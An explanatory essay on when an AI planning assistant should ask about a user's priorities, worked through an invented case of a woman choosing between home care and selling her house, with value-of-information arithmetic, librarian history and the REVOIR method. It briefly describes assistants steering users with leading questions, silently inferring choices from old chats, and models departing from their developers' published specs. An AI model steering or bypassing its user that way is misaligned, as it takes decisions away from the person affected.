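# When a planning assistant should ask about a user's priorities, and how its questions shape the answers

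## What a planning assistant does not know when the request arrives

An AI planning assistant is software, built on a large language model, that turns a person's request into a plan and sometimes carries out the steps. People ask it to help them arrange a holiday, rebuild a website, or think through a career change or the care of a parent. The request almost never contains everything the plan depends on, so the assistant has to guess the rest or ask. Guessing is quick but sometimes wrong. Questions take up the person's time, and their wording can bias the answers.

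Researchers use the term *preference elicitation* for finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. A *clarifying question* is one the assistant asks before acting, to learn something the request left out. Such questions matter most for a *high-stakes plan*, where a wrong choice would seriously harm the user or be hard to undo.

Ana, an invented user, is 61 and has a diagnosis that will limit her mobility. She asks an assistant to plan her next three years, and two plans look workable. Under Plan A, she stays at home with paid carers. Under Plan B, she sells the house and moves to assisted living, and the sale would make it very hard to move back. Plan A is better for her if independence comes first, and Plan B if safety does, but she has not told the assistant which matters more to her.

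### A fact, a permission or a priority

The assistant lacks some facts, such as whether Ana's only bathroom is upstairs and how much the house would sell for. Questions of fact have right and wrong answers, which are often available from sources other than Ana, such as an estate agent, her doctor or a floor plan. A fact can also make further questions pointless. If her savings would pay for only four months of carers, Plan A is ruled out, and asking her to choose between the plans would be a little cruel.

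The assistant may also lack permission to act. Ana has not said whether it may send her diagnosis to a care agency or put the house on the market. Only she can give that permission, and she can give it one step at a time.

The assistant also does not know Ana's *priority*, meaning how much weight she gives one goal against another when a plan cannot fully serve both. Floor plans and bank statements do not contain this information, and an assistant can easily mistake permission for a priority. Suppose it asks whether it may book a visit to an assisted-living home on Thursday, and Ana agrees. She may be curious, polite, or keen to rule the place out. If the assistant records her "yes" as a sign that she puts safety first, it is assuming a priority it never asked her about.

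Priorities also differ from tastes and lasting values. Ana likes her carers to come after nine and can't stand the smell of lilies. Either plan can accommodate both tastes, and a phone call can fix a mistake. As for her values, she may have prized self-reliance all her life and cared just as long about not frightening her children. Values like these apply to many decisions, so they don't settle this one. She holds both, and choosing either plan means favoring one over the other. A priority is specific to a particular choice. She could put independence first when she decides where to live and safety first when she decides whether to keep driving. So an assistant that remembers years of her conversations might know her tastes and values rather well and still not know which plan she wants.

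Asking Ana about her priorities risks *steering* her. Steering here means changing a user's answer through wording, order, defaults or omissions that give no reason relevant to the choice. "You'd want to stay in your own home, wouldn't you?" is an example. Telling Ana that the local care agency has no night staff may also change her answer, but it gives her a relevant reason. Developers can't try out thousands of phrasings on people in Ana's position, so they often train or test an assistant with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a user with given wishes.

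### Librarians, then software

Librarians worked on a version of this problem long before computers. By 1876 eleven American states had a total of 188 free public libraries, according to the textbook chapter *History and Functions of Reference Service*, and many of the new readers did not know how to use one. That year Samuel Swett Green, the librarian of Worcester, Massachusetts, argued in a paper at the first American Library Association conference that librarians should talk to readers and help them in person. Tyckoson (2003), in *On the desirableness of personal relations between librarians and readers*, held that the functions Green set out still form the core of reference work.

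According to Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, Green thought scholars and people of standing would simply say what they wanted, while schoolchildren and "modest men in the humbler walks of life" needed encouragement first. He also wrote that a librarian should be as reluctant to let an inquirer leave unanswered as a shopkeeper is to let a customer leave without buying. The comparison is slightly awkward, since a shopkeeper has an interest in what the customer picks.

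This led to the reference interview, in which the librarian answers a question with questions. Goldin traces its theory to the information scientist Robert Taylor, who in 1968 described four stages of a need. A person first senses a gap without having words for it, then forms a rambling description, then a clear statement, and finally trims the statement into whatever form the library (or the search box) seems likely to accept. The librarian hears only the trimmed version and has to work backwards. "Plan my next three years" looks like a trimmed request of this sort. Taylor thought the person's purpose was probably the most important thing to learn, and the librarians he interviewed told him that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. In 1986 Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney turned the idea into a technique called neutral questioning, in which the librarian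 finds out what situation brought the reader in and how they will use the information, instead of guessing at the topic. Dewdney's field research found that users got more helpful answers from librarians with this training.

Librarians could assume that a person at the desk wanted help, but software often can't assume this about its users. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, sets out twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users. The fifth is that when a system is uncertain about a user's intentions, it should be able to hold an efficient dialogue about them, while taking into account the drawbacks of bothering the user needlessly.

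Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule a meeting. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. For each option, it took the value of the result if the user wanted the service and the value if the user didn't, weighted each by its probability, and added the two. It chose the option with the highest total, called the expected utility. Some made-up values on Horvitz's scale from zero to one show how the rule works.

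| LookOut's option | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it is worth *p*, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.375, asking is best between 0.375 and 0.875, and opening the calendar is best above 0.875. Different values move the two thresholds. For instance, a needless interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program needs more confidence before it acts. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves.

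The three-way choice carries over to Ana, but she can't undo a house sale as easily as a LookOut user can close an unwanted calendar. LookOut also asked about something the user could answer at once, whereas Ana may never have had to weigh independence against safety. Another of Horvitz's principles, to do less under uncertainty but do it correctly, suits her case better than the arithmetic does. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Ana's assistant could similarly prepare the steps that both plans share, such as a professional assessment of her mobility, and do nothing about the house until it knows more.

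### How current products ask

Today's assistants have asking built in, though to varying degrees. ChatGPT's "deep research" tool reads sources and then writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the tool may first ask the user clarifying questions to confirm the goals. It also proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the work starts and redirect while it runs. An editable plan is another way of asking, because it gives the user a guess to correct. It works best for users who would notice what is wrong with the guess.

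Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes clarifying questions from permission requests in its documentation for developers who build agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. Claude can pause to ask permission, for example before deleting files, or to ask a clarifying question when a task has several valid approaches. For clarification, Claude writes one to four questions, each with two to four options. The developer's program shows them to the user and returns the selections. Anthropic acknowledges that the options won't always cover what users want and explains how developers can add an "Other" choice with a free-text field, which isn't included by default.

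Anthropic's design keeps permissions separate from everything else, but it uses the same form to ask about missing facts and missing priorities. That is probably fine for a coding project. But Claude could ask Ana the most important question of the next three years through a short menu it wrote, in the same format it would use to ask which database she prefers.

Whether a user sees an assistant's question can depend on how a developer runs the assistant. The coding tool Cursor let its agent ask users multiple-choice questions in its editor. But according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor python sdk use*, when a developer ran the same agent locally through Cursor's software kit, the system automatically declined the questions and the developer's program never received them. The developer who started the thread found the open points listed in the agent's plan as "pending your confirmation".

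OpenAI also gives more general guidance in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. For Ana, selling the house depends on such assumptions, but booking the mobility assessment doesn't. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said that models need to understand intentions and values well enough to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In the same update, OpenAI makes human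 agency one of the five values and explains it as strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves.

Those two aims can conflict. The better an assistant gets at inferring preferences from old conversations, the fewer questions it needs to ask, and for matters of taste this has no downside. But if Ana has spent two years chatting about her garden, the assistant may infer that she wants to stay with it, and she may never learn that the assistant based its choice on those chats.

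### People who bring the decision itself

All of this matters more because people ask assistants to make decisions for them as well as to supply facts. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do this. It sorts messages about subjective personal matters by whether the person wants the model to make the judgment or to help them reach their own. The paper calls the first kind oracle use. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" is an example, while a request for some options for the evening belongs to the second kind. Ana's request is oracle use by this standard.

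The messages came from three sources. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024, and about 60,000 of its prompts passed a first filter for personal content. ThoughtTrace, from 2026, holds some 8,500 prompts from 1,058 people. For the third source, which was new, 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude donated an analysis of their own histories, covering about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. A language model sorted the messages into nine categories. On a test sample, it agreed with each of two human annotators a little over 70% of the time.

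In both public collections, oracle use made up more than 90% of requests for help understanding someone or judging whether something was right. It made up about 45% of requests from people choosing what to do, so a large minority of them wanted the model to make the choice.

In WildChat, the share of oracle use did not change significantly. Among the donors, the odds that the same person's personal questions took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. But oracle use stayed flat as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because they made fewer requests for ghost-written messages. WildChat also stops in May 2024, so the two results don't really contradict each other. The donors are a small and unusual group (frequent users who were willing to upload their histories), and the models they used changed a great deal over those years. Regular users seem to be handing over this kind of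 question more often, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their own most frequent kind of use. Asking the model to decide was the most common use in their messages, but they ranked it third. When asked how they would like an AI system to respond to such questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. One donor wrote, as Ana might have, that under stress or when facing big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me."

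The form of a request is weak evidence of how much the person wants to delegate, and some models seem to assume more delegation than it supports. Cheng and colleagues had models choose, before answering, whether a user wanted to get a fast answer, learn, or work the matter out alone. Three commercial models chose the fast answer for 47 to 58% of prompts, while four smaller open models chose it for at most 8%.

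The researchers also retrained the four open models to give fewer verdicts. The retrained models were more likely to ask clarifying questions, and they scored lower on an automatic quality measure. Human raters also liked them slightly less, choosing their responses 46% of the time. Other raters, asked which response would help them develop their own interpretation, chose the retrained models 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The gap of about 7 points between the two groups of raters was significant, which suggests that what people want from an assistant depends a little on how they are asked.

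Ana's assistant therefore has to judge whether to ask her, given how well it could guess her priorities and how bad a wrong guess would be for her. If it does ask, it has to word the question so that the decision remains hers, even though she may be forming her preference as she answers.

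## Deciding whether to ask before planning

An assistant can estimate how useful a question would be before asking it. It works out which plan it would choose now and which it would choose after each possible answer, then compares how well the user would do on average with and without the answer. The expected improvement from knowing the answer is called the *value of information*. The assistant should ask if this value outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966).

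In Horvitz's LookOut, someone had to supply a number for how useful it was to ask the user a question. An assistant can instead calculate that number from the plans, using the value of information.

### What an answer from Ana is worth

Suppose the assistant scores each plan by how well Ana's next three years would go, given her priority.

| | Independence comes first | Safety comes first |
|---|---|---|
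| Plan A: stay at home with carers | 90 | 30 |
| Plan B: sell the house, move to assisted living | 20 | 80 |

The assistant also estimates a 0.6 chance that independence matters most to her, based on little more than how she writes about her home. Plan A is then worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 points on average, and Plan B is worth 44. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should choose Plan A.

Suppose the assistant asks, and Ana's answer is certain to be right. Six times in ten she says "independence" and gets Plan A, worth 90. Four times in ten she says "safety" and gets Plan B, worth 80. The average is 86, so asking is worth 86 − 66 = 20 points.

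In the general version, let θ stand for the user's priority, *a* for a plan, U(*a*, θ) for the plan's score under that priority, and *y* for an answer.

Value now = the maximum over plans *a* of Σ P(θ) × U(*a*, θ), summing over priorities θ

Value after asking = Σ P(*y*) × [the maximum over plans *a* of Σ P(θ given *y*) × U(*a*, θ)], with the outer sum over answers *y*

The value of information is the expected score when the assistant picks a plan after hearing from Ana, minus the expected score when it has to pick one plan to cover all the priorities she might have. Each plan's score under a given set of priorities is the same in both cases.

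The burden a question puts on Ana, in time and worry, has to be measured in the same points. If it is 5 points, asking still comes out 15 ahead. The 5 and the scores in the table are guesses, and the two columns are a simplification because Ana's real priority is a matter of degree. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which of these guesses matter.

The value of asking depends a lot on how reliable her answer is. She may be tired or may never have thought about the choice, or the wording may have pushed her toward one answer. Suppose her answer is right 80% of the time, whichever priority she has. An answer of "independence" changes nothing, because the assistant would have chosen Plan A anyway. An answer of "safety" switches her to Plan B. The probability that she says "safety" and is right is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and she then gains 50 points. The probability that she says "safety" and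 is wrong is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and she then loses 70. The average gain from asking is 16 − 8.4 = 7.6 points, which raises the total from 66 to 73.6.

So an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth less than half as much as one that is always right. If it were right less than about 68% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the assistant should choose Plan A whatever she said. The assistant would also have no reason to ask if it started out more than 74% sure that independence came first, because an 80% reliable answer couldn't change its choice.

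An answer is worth less when the stakes are lower. If all the differences between the plans were a tenth as large, as they might be for the hour her carers arrive, a perfectly reliable answer would be worth 2 points, less than the 5 points lost by asking.

### When Ana can undo a mistake

All of this assumes that Ana can't change plans later. Suppose instead that she can switch to the right plan at a loss of 10 points. If the assistant starts with Plan A and safety turns out to come first, she moves to Plan B and ends with 70 points instead of 30. Acting first is now worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 points.

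| | A wrong plan is permanent | Ana can correct a wrong plan at a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 66 | 82 |
| Ask, and the answer is always right | 86 | 86 |
| Value of that answer | 20 | 4 |
| Ask, and the answer is right 80% of the time | 73.6 | 84 |
| Value of that answer | 7.6 | 2 |

With a cost of 5, the assistant should ask in the first column and act in the second. Ana's priorities are equally uncertain in both columns, which differ only in what happens after a mistake.

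Her real situation falls between the two. She could try Plan A first and sell the house next year, but not the other way round. If only Plan A can be reversed, an 80% reliable answer is worth nothing. Following her answer would give 76.8 on average, because she would sometimes sell the house by mistake, while starting with Plan A regardless would give 82. But it would be hard to defend an assistant that ignored Ana because she might be wrong about herself. The assistant should instead get a more reliable answer before anything is sold, and keep the reversible plan going in the meantime.

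The figure of 82 may be too high. A loss of 10 is too low an estimate if Ana discovers the mistake by falling on the stairs. The calculation also assumes that she will notice a wrong plan and object, which people often fail to do. If she corrected one only half the time, acting first would be worth 74, and a reliable answer would again be worth 12.

### Why a free answer shouldn't hurt

If asking took no time or effort, an ideal assistant would never expect to do worse by asking, because it could ignore the answer. With the 80% reliable answer, Ana says "independence" 56% of the time, which makes Plan A worth about 81.4, and "safety" 44% of the time, which makes it worth about 46.4. The weighted average is 66, the same as Plan A's value before the question. The assistant gains because it can switch to Plan B, which is worth 63.6, when she says "safety". Switching only when the new plan looks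 better can't lower the average.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a short proof of the general result. Each plan's expected score is a straight-line function of the assistant's probabilities, so the best plan's expected score forms a curve that bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of values along such a curve is never less than its value at the average point, so the expected score with asking is at least as high as the expected score without it. If the assistant would choose the same plan after every answer, the two scores are equal and the question has no value.

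The proof assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows. The same plans must be available before and after the question, and each must be exactly as good for Ana as it was. A question can violate this assumption by frightening her or by causing her to form a preference she didn't have. She may then be happier or unhappier with Plan A than if nobody had asked.

The proof also assumes that the assistant knows how reliable the answers are. Suppose it takes Ana at her word when her answer is right only 60% of the time. Following her answers then gives 61.2 points on average, less than the 66 it would get without asking. This is why leading questions are dangerous, since they can make an answer less reliable without making the user sound less sure.

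Real assistants also don't have a fixed list of plans. They draft new ones after each answer, and a good answer may not help if the next draft is bad. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a second result for this case. Suppose the scores span 70 points, and each new draft has at least a 70% chance of coming within 2 points of the best possible plan. If the assistant writes one draft, asking is guaranteed to be worthwhile when the answer is worth more than 22.4 points to an ideal planner. If it writes five and keeps the best, that threshold drops to about 2.2 points. Ana's fully reliable answer, worth 20 points, is enough for the guarantee with five drafts but not with one. Asking her could still be useful with one draft, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

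### When the assistant can't trust its probabilities

The 0.6 is the least certain number in the calculation. After three messages with Ana, an assistant has little basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.4, and Plan B becomes the better guess if the value is below about 0.42.

*Minimax regret* is a rule that chooses the plan whose worst regret is smallest, without using probabilities. A plan's regret is how far its score falls short of the best plan's score, given what turns out to be true. If safety comes first, Plan A scores 30 and Plan B scores 80, so Plan A's regret is 50. If independence comes first, Plan A scores 90 and Plan B scores 20, so Plan B's regret is 70. Each plan has zero regret in the other case, so the rule chooses Plan A.

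Asking looks very good by this standard. If Ana's answer is reliable and asking carries a 5-point penalty, the worst regret is 5, because she gets the right plan either way. The assistant would ask at any penalty below 50, whereas the expected-value calculation favors asking only below 20. For a decision like a house sale, some extra caution seems right.

But the rule ignores good evidence along with bad. If Ana had said for years that she would never leave her home, the assistant would still give the possibility that she prefers safety as much weight as before. The ranking can also depend on plans that nobody would choose. A nursing home with round-the-clock staff might score 10 if independence comes first and 105 if safety does. Adding it to the options raises Plan A's worst regret to 75, while Plan B's stays at 70 and the nursing home's is 80. The rule now picks Plan B over Plan A, although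 neither plan has changed.

Minimax regret therefore works better as a check than as a replacement. If the assistant gets the same recommendation at probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the exact probability matters little. If the recommendation changes, as it does for Ana, that is a reason to ask.

### REVOIR, a method for ordinary conversation

Ana's case has two plans and two priorities, but most requests don't come with the plans and priorities already listed. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues presented REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a way of estimating the value of a question in ordinary conversation. It runs on an existing language model and needs no further training. The underlying theory treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which the assistant shares the user's goals but starts out unsure what they are.

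REVOIR starts by having the language model write several guesses about what the user wants (five in the question-answering tests). For Ana, the guesses might include staying independent as long as possible, avoiding a fall, and not becoming a burden on her children. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to one. The rescaled scores represent its beliefs about the user's intent. After each new message, the model rescores the list and can drop or add guesses.

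Next, the model drafts candidate questions, again five in the question-answering tests. For each one it simulates the answers, playing a user with each of the guessed wishes in turn. REVOIR updates its beliefs as if each answer were real, drafts the response it would then give, and has the model grade that response. The average grade, weighted by how likely each guess is, gives the value of the situation after asking. (The paper uses "value of information" for this whole amount, without subtracting the value of acting now. The comparison comes later.)

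REVOIR then subtracts a penalty for the burden the exchange would place on the user. In the question-answering tests, the penalty depended on length. One setting allowed 100 words for the assistant's message and 50 for the user's without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the allowance.

REVOIR compares the value of acting now with the value of asking its best question. The value of acting starts with the grade of the response the assistant could give. If the user can reply with a correction, REVOIR adds the expected value of trying again and subtracts a penalty for the work of writing the correction. It asks the question only if asking has the higher value, and it repeats the comparison after the user answers.

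REVOIR approximates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its most likely guess, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a 40% chance. This is reasonable if users notice every mistake, but it overestimates the chance of a correction when the assistant is unsure and makes a mistake the user can't see.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible readings and an answer for each reading. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one of the readings in mind, and it also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Models that answered immediately scored roughly 0.50 to 0.56. Even models that were given the correct answer to rephrase scored only 0.62 or 0.63, so there was little room for improvement.

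With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored 0.537 when it asked roughly two questions per conversation and only 0.553 when it asked 5.6. A comparison version chose questions for information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not it changes the response. That version asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54.

In another version of the test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR needed two to four clarifications per conversation, counting both questions and corrections, and scored 0.56 to 0.57. The information-gain version's best score was slightly higher, at 0.58, but it needed 6.9 clarifications, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grades in 41 of 57. Because the methods' scores differ by only a few hundredths,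 the reduction in questions is a firmer result than the improvement in answers.

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to planning. An assistant in a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects carries out tasks such as making an omelet for breakfast. The simulated user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of these preferences for the kinds of user in the benchmark's training set and 49.5% for new kinds. An assistant that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions.

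When the researchers also gave REVOIR examples of other users' preferences, the figures rose to 58.8% and 56.0%. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this kitchen reached 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. With the examples, REVOIR now beat the always-ask assistant too, by about 6 points. When answers are free, an ideal planner can't do better by getting fewer of them, so the always-ask assistant presumably used its answers poorly. It also lacked REVOIR's examples.

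Most of the preferences in ADAPT are tastes, like Ana's preference about lilies. The assistant can satisfy several at once, for example by serving oat milk and bringing the drinks first. CondAmbigQA is about which question the user meant. Neither test makes a simulated user give up one important goal for another, and the users know what they want before the assistant asks. The results are good evidence that the calculation reduces the number of questions, but weaker evidence that it would work well for Ana.

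The researchers also tested whether a model could decide correctly whether to ask through reasoning alone. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort using ReAct, a common set-up in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications. Its answers improved only a little, and not steadily. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models used their extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed to ask. An assistant that did this could give Ana a well-reasoned plan based on the wrong priority.

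REVOIR has limits of its own. It looks only one step ahead, valuing each question as if the assistant had to act right after the answer. Suppose the assistant is 75% sure that Ana puts independence first, and each answer is right 80% of the time. One answer is worth nothing, because even "safety" wouldn't change the plan. Two independent answers are worth 5.9 points, because two in a row for safety would. An assistant that looks one step ahead never asks the first question, so it never gets to the second. (Asking Ana the same thing twice wouldn't give independent answers. Asking about a bad day last winter and then about her hopes for next year might come closer.)

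REVOIR also can't fully mix questions with partial action, such as booking Ana's mobility assessment while she thinks about the house. It was tested only with simulated users. It held up reasonably well when the researchers made those users inattentive, but they call testing with real people an important next step.

### Simpler rules

The simplest alternative is to always ask, but moving someone into care involves dozens of small decisions. Twenty questions at 5 points each would take 100 points from Ana, more than either plan could give her. The advantage of always asking is that the assistant doesn't depend on its own estimate of what she wants. Suppose an assistant that uses the calculation wrongly puts the chance that she wants independence at 0.95. It then values a reliable answer at 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points and doesn't ask, even though at the correct figure of 0.6 the answer was worth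 20. The calculation can't correct for overconfidence in its inputs. A sensible compromise is to ask before every irreversible step and use the calculation for the rest.

Another rule is to keep asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. This rule is easy to build because it needs no scores for the plans. At odds of 60 to 40, entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 97% of its maximum, so the assistant would almost certainly ask Ana about her priorities. It would also ask about the color of her new curtains if it were equally unsure about that. In the CondAmbigQA test with Llama-3.1-8B, an assistant using a threshold rule asked about four questions per conversation and still had the lowest scores of the methods that held longer exchanges. When users could correct mistakes, it reached 12 clarifications and still scored below REVOIR, because the rule couldn't account for the possibility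 that a correction might take less effort than another question.

The assistant can also draft a plan and state its assumptions, somewhat as ChatGPT does with its editable research plans. Ana's assistant might introduce Plan A with "This assumes that staying independent matters more to you than being safe; if not, Plan B is better." A draft is easy to change until somebody acts on it. If Ana always corrects a wrong draft and loses 1 point by doing so, the draft is worth 85.6 points, compared with 81 for asking a reliable question that takes off 5 points.

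If she would correct a wrong draft only half the time, the draft's value drops to 75.8, and asking is better. The two options break even when she would correct it about 77% of the time. So a draft suits a user who reads it closely and feels free to object. Someone who is ill, or impressed by a well-organized document, may agree to Plan A because it is the one she was shown. For a high-stakes plan, the assistant can still draft first, as long as it then asks about the assumption separately and waits for an answer.

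### What developers tell their models

Developers have been much less specific. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the first version of the spec included a default of asking clarifying questions "when necessary". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that by 2025 the spec had a guideline about stating assumptions and asking "when appropriate". In the October version (OpenAI, 2025), the clause about actions that depend on assumptions ends with "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The clause is meant to prevent mistakes such as deleting every file when a user says "clean up my desktop".

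That clause covers half of the calculation. If an action depends on an assumption, the user's answer could change it, and if no answer would change anything, the value of information is zero. But "appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much a mistake would matter and how much a question would annoy the user. Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI tells the assistant to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email.

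The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if it can, check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, and ask for clarification as needed. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. It should also separate what a user said from what it inferred, and not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference.

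KIberblick describes one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A value-of-information calculation supports this rule. If there is a 3% chance that the new details are fraudulent and the bill is for $2,000, paying without asking would lose the user $60 on average, while asking would take a minute of their time. The agent can pay the other bills without asking.

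Ana's case is harder because the model has to recognize that there is an assumption. Comparing two invoices reveals changed bank details, but a request to plan three years of care doesn't indicate that two of her goals conflict. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the new version as a whole, that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

He also notes that OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody using the model can override, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also expanded the guidance. Letting an expert switch off confirmations makes sense, but Ana might say "just handle everything" on a bad afternoon, and it would be a stretch to read that as consent to sell her home without asking her again.

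Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a different kind of document. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. An approach based on character can adapt to cases that no rule covers, but it makes Claude's decisions to stop and ask harder for an outsider to predict. Anthropic's developer documentation is more concrete on this point and describes separate mechanisms for permission and clarification.

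Models also don't always follow their developers' published guidance. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' published principles, with a model from the same developer as judge. Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Those models are now old, and some failures came from the wording of the rules. For instance, the judges marked models down for giving CPR instructions in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule called for generic advice. But OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models still didn't fully reflect the Model Spec.

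The value-of-information formula and OpenAI's guidance differ when the assistant is confident. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider what users might decide on reflection without treating its prediction as a decision they have already made. The formula doesn't make that distinction. If the assistant is 95% confident that Ana puts independence first, a reliable answer is worth 2.5 points and asking subtracts 5, so under the formula it should go ahead without asking.

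Developers could fix this by adding points for consulting the user. If Ana values being consulted at 10 points, asking scores higher even when the assistant has guessed correctly. She might well give it more points for the sale of her house and none for the brand of her kettle.

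## Choosing the question, and helping a user who has no answer yet

Ana will tire of questions long before the assistant runs out of them, so it has to ask the most useful ones first. Many systems rank questions by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty, usually measured in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty before asking is their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The information gain is this entropy minus the average entropy remaining after the answer.

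Suppose the assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to want her carers in the morning or the evening. Her answer would resolve one bit of uncertainty. It might improve the schedule a little, but it can't change the choice between Plan A and Plan B. Asking which goal comes first would resolve slightly less uncertainty, because the assistant already leans 60 to 40 towards independence.

| Question for Ana | Information gain | Value for choosing between A and B |
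|---|---|---|
| Morning or evening carers? | 1 bit | 0 points |
| Independence or safety first? (answer always right) | 0.97 bits | 20 points |
| Independence or safety first? (answer right 80% of the time) | 0.27 bits | 7.6 points |

An assistant that ranked questions by information gain would ask about the carers first. It would prefer that question even more strongly if Ana found the one about priorities harder to answer, because unreliable answers resolve less uncertainty. Ranking by information gain therefore favors questions that people find easy, which are mostly about tastes.

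De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter. Asking whether a candidate would relocate and asking whether they prefer coffee to tea can each yield one bit, but only the first answer is much use to the recruiter. They also point out that value of information can only be measured against a decision. A candidate who mentions having worked at NASA opens up a line of questions nobody had planned. Ana might mention that her sister has an empty ground-floor flat, which would add a Plan C. A calculation over Plans A and B gives that remark no value, so it makes sense to start with an open question, such as what she has already considered.

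Without a decision to measure against, the assistant has to judge what is worth pursuing, and models judge this quite differently. De Lima and Yang had 11 open-weight models rate whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. For most pairs of models, the ratings had a correlation between 0.20 and 0.60. The model an assistant runs on may therefore considerably affect which of Ana's remarks it follows up.

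*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that needs neither bits nor points. When a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown, the assistant can act if the same apartment is best either way. It should ask if each possible preference has an acceptable apartment but no apartment is acceptable under both. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, learning more about preferences can't help, so the assistant should propose loosening one of the limits. The test correctly rules out the question about carers and keeps the one about priorities. However, it treats remote and likely possibilities alike, so an assistant that relied on it alone would ask too many questions.

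### Questions that pay off later

Because REVOIR looks only one step ahead, it can miss a question that is useful only for later steps. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) deals with this by treating the whole conversation as one problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case how much the user values each outcome. At every step the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes the decision, which ends the process. Boutilier assumes that questions change the system's beliefs but not the user's values.

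Let *P* be the system's current beliefs and V(*P*) the best score it can expect from here on.

V(*P*) = the larger of these two:

- the expected score of the best decision now
- the maximum over questions *q* of [Σ P(*y*) × V(*P* after answer *y*)] − the cost of *q*, summing over answers *y*

Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of any questions that might follow it. (Boutilier also discounts later rewards slightly.)

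In one example, six outcomes form a ring. On a scale from zero to one, the user values two neighboring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. The system doesn't know which pair the user prefers. It can choose a gamble that gives one of two neighboring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75.

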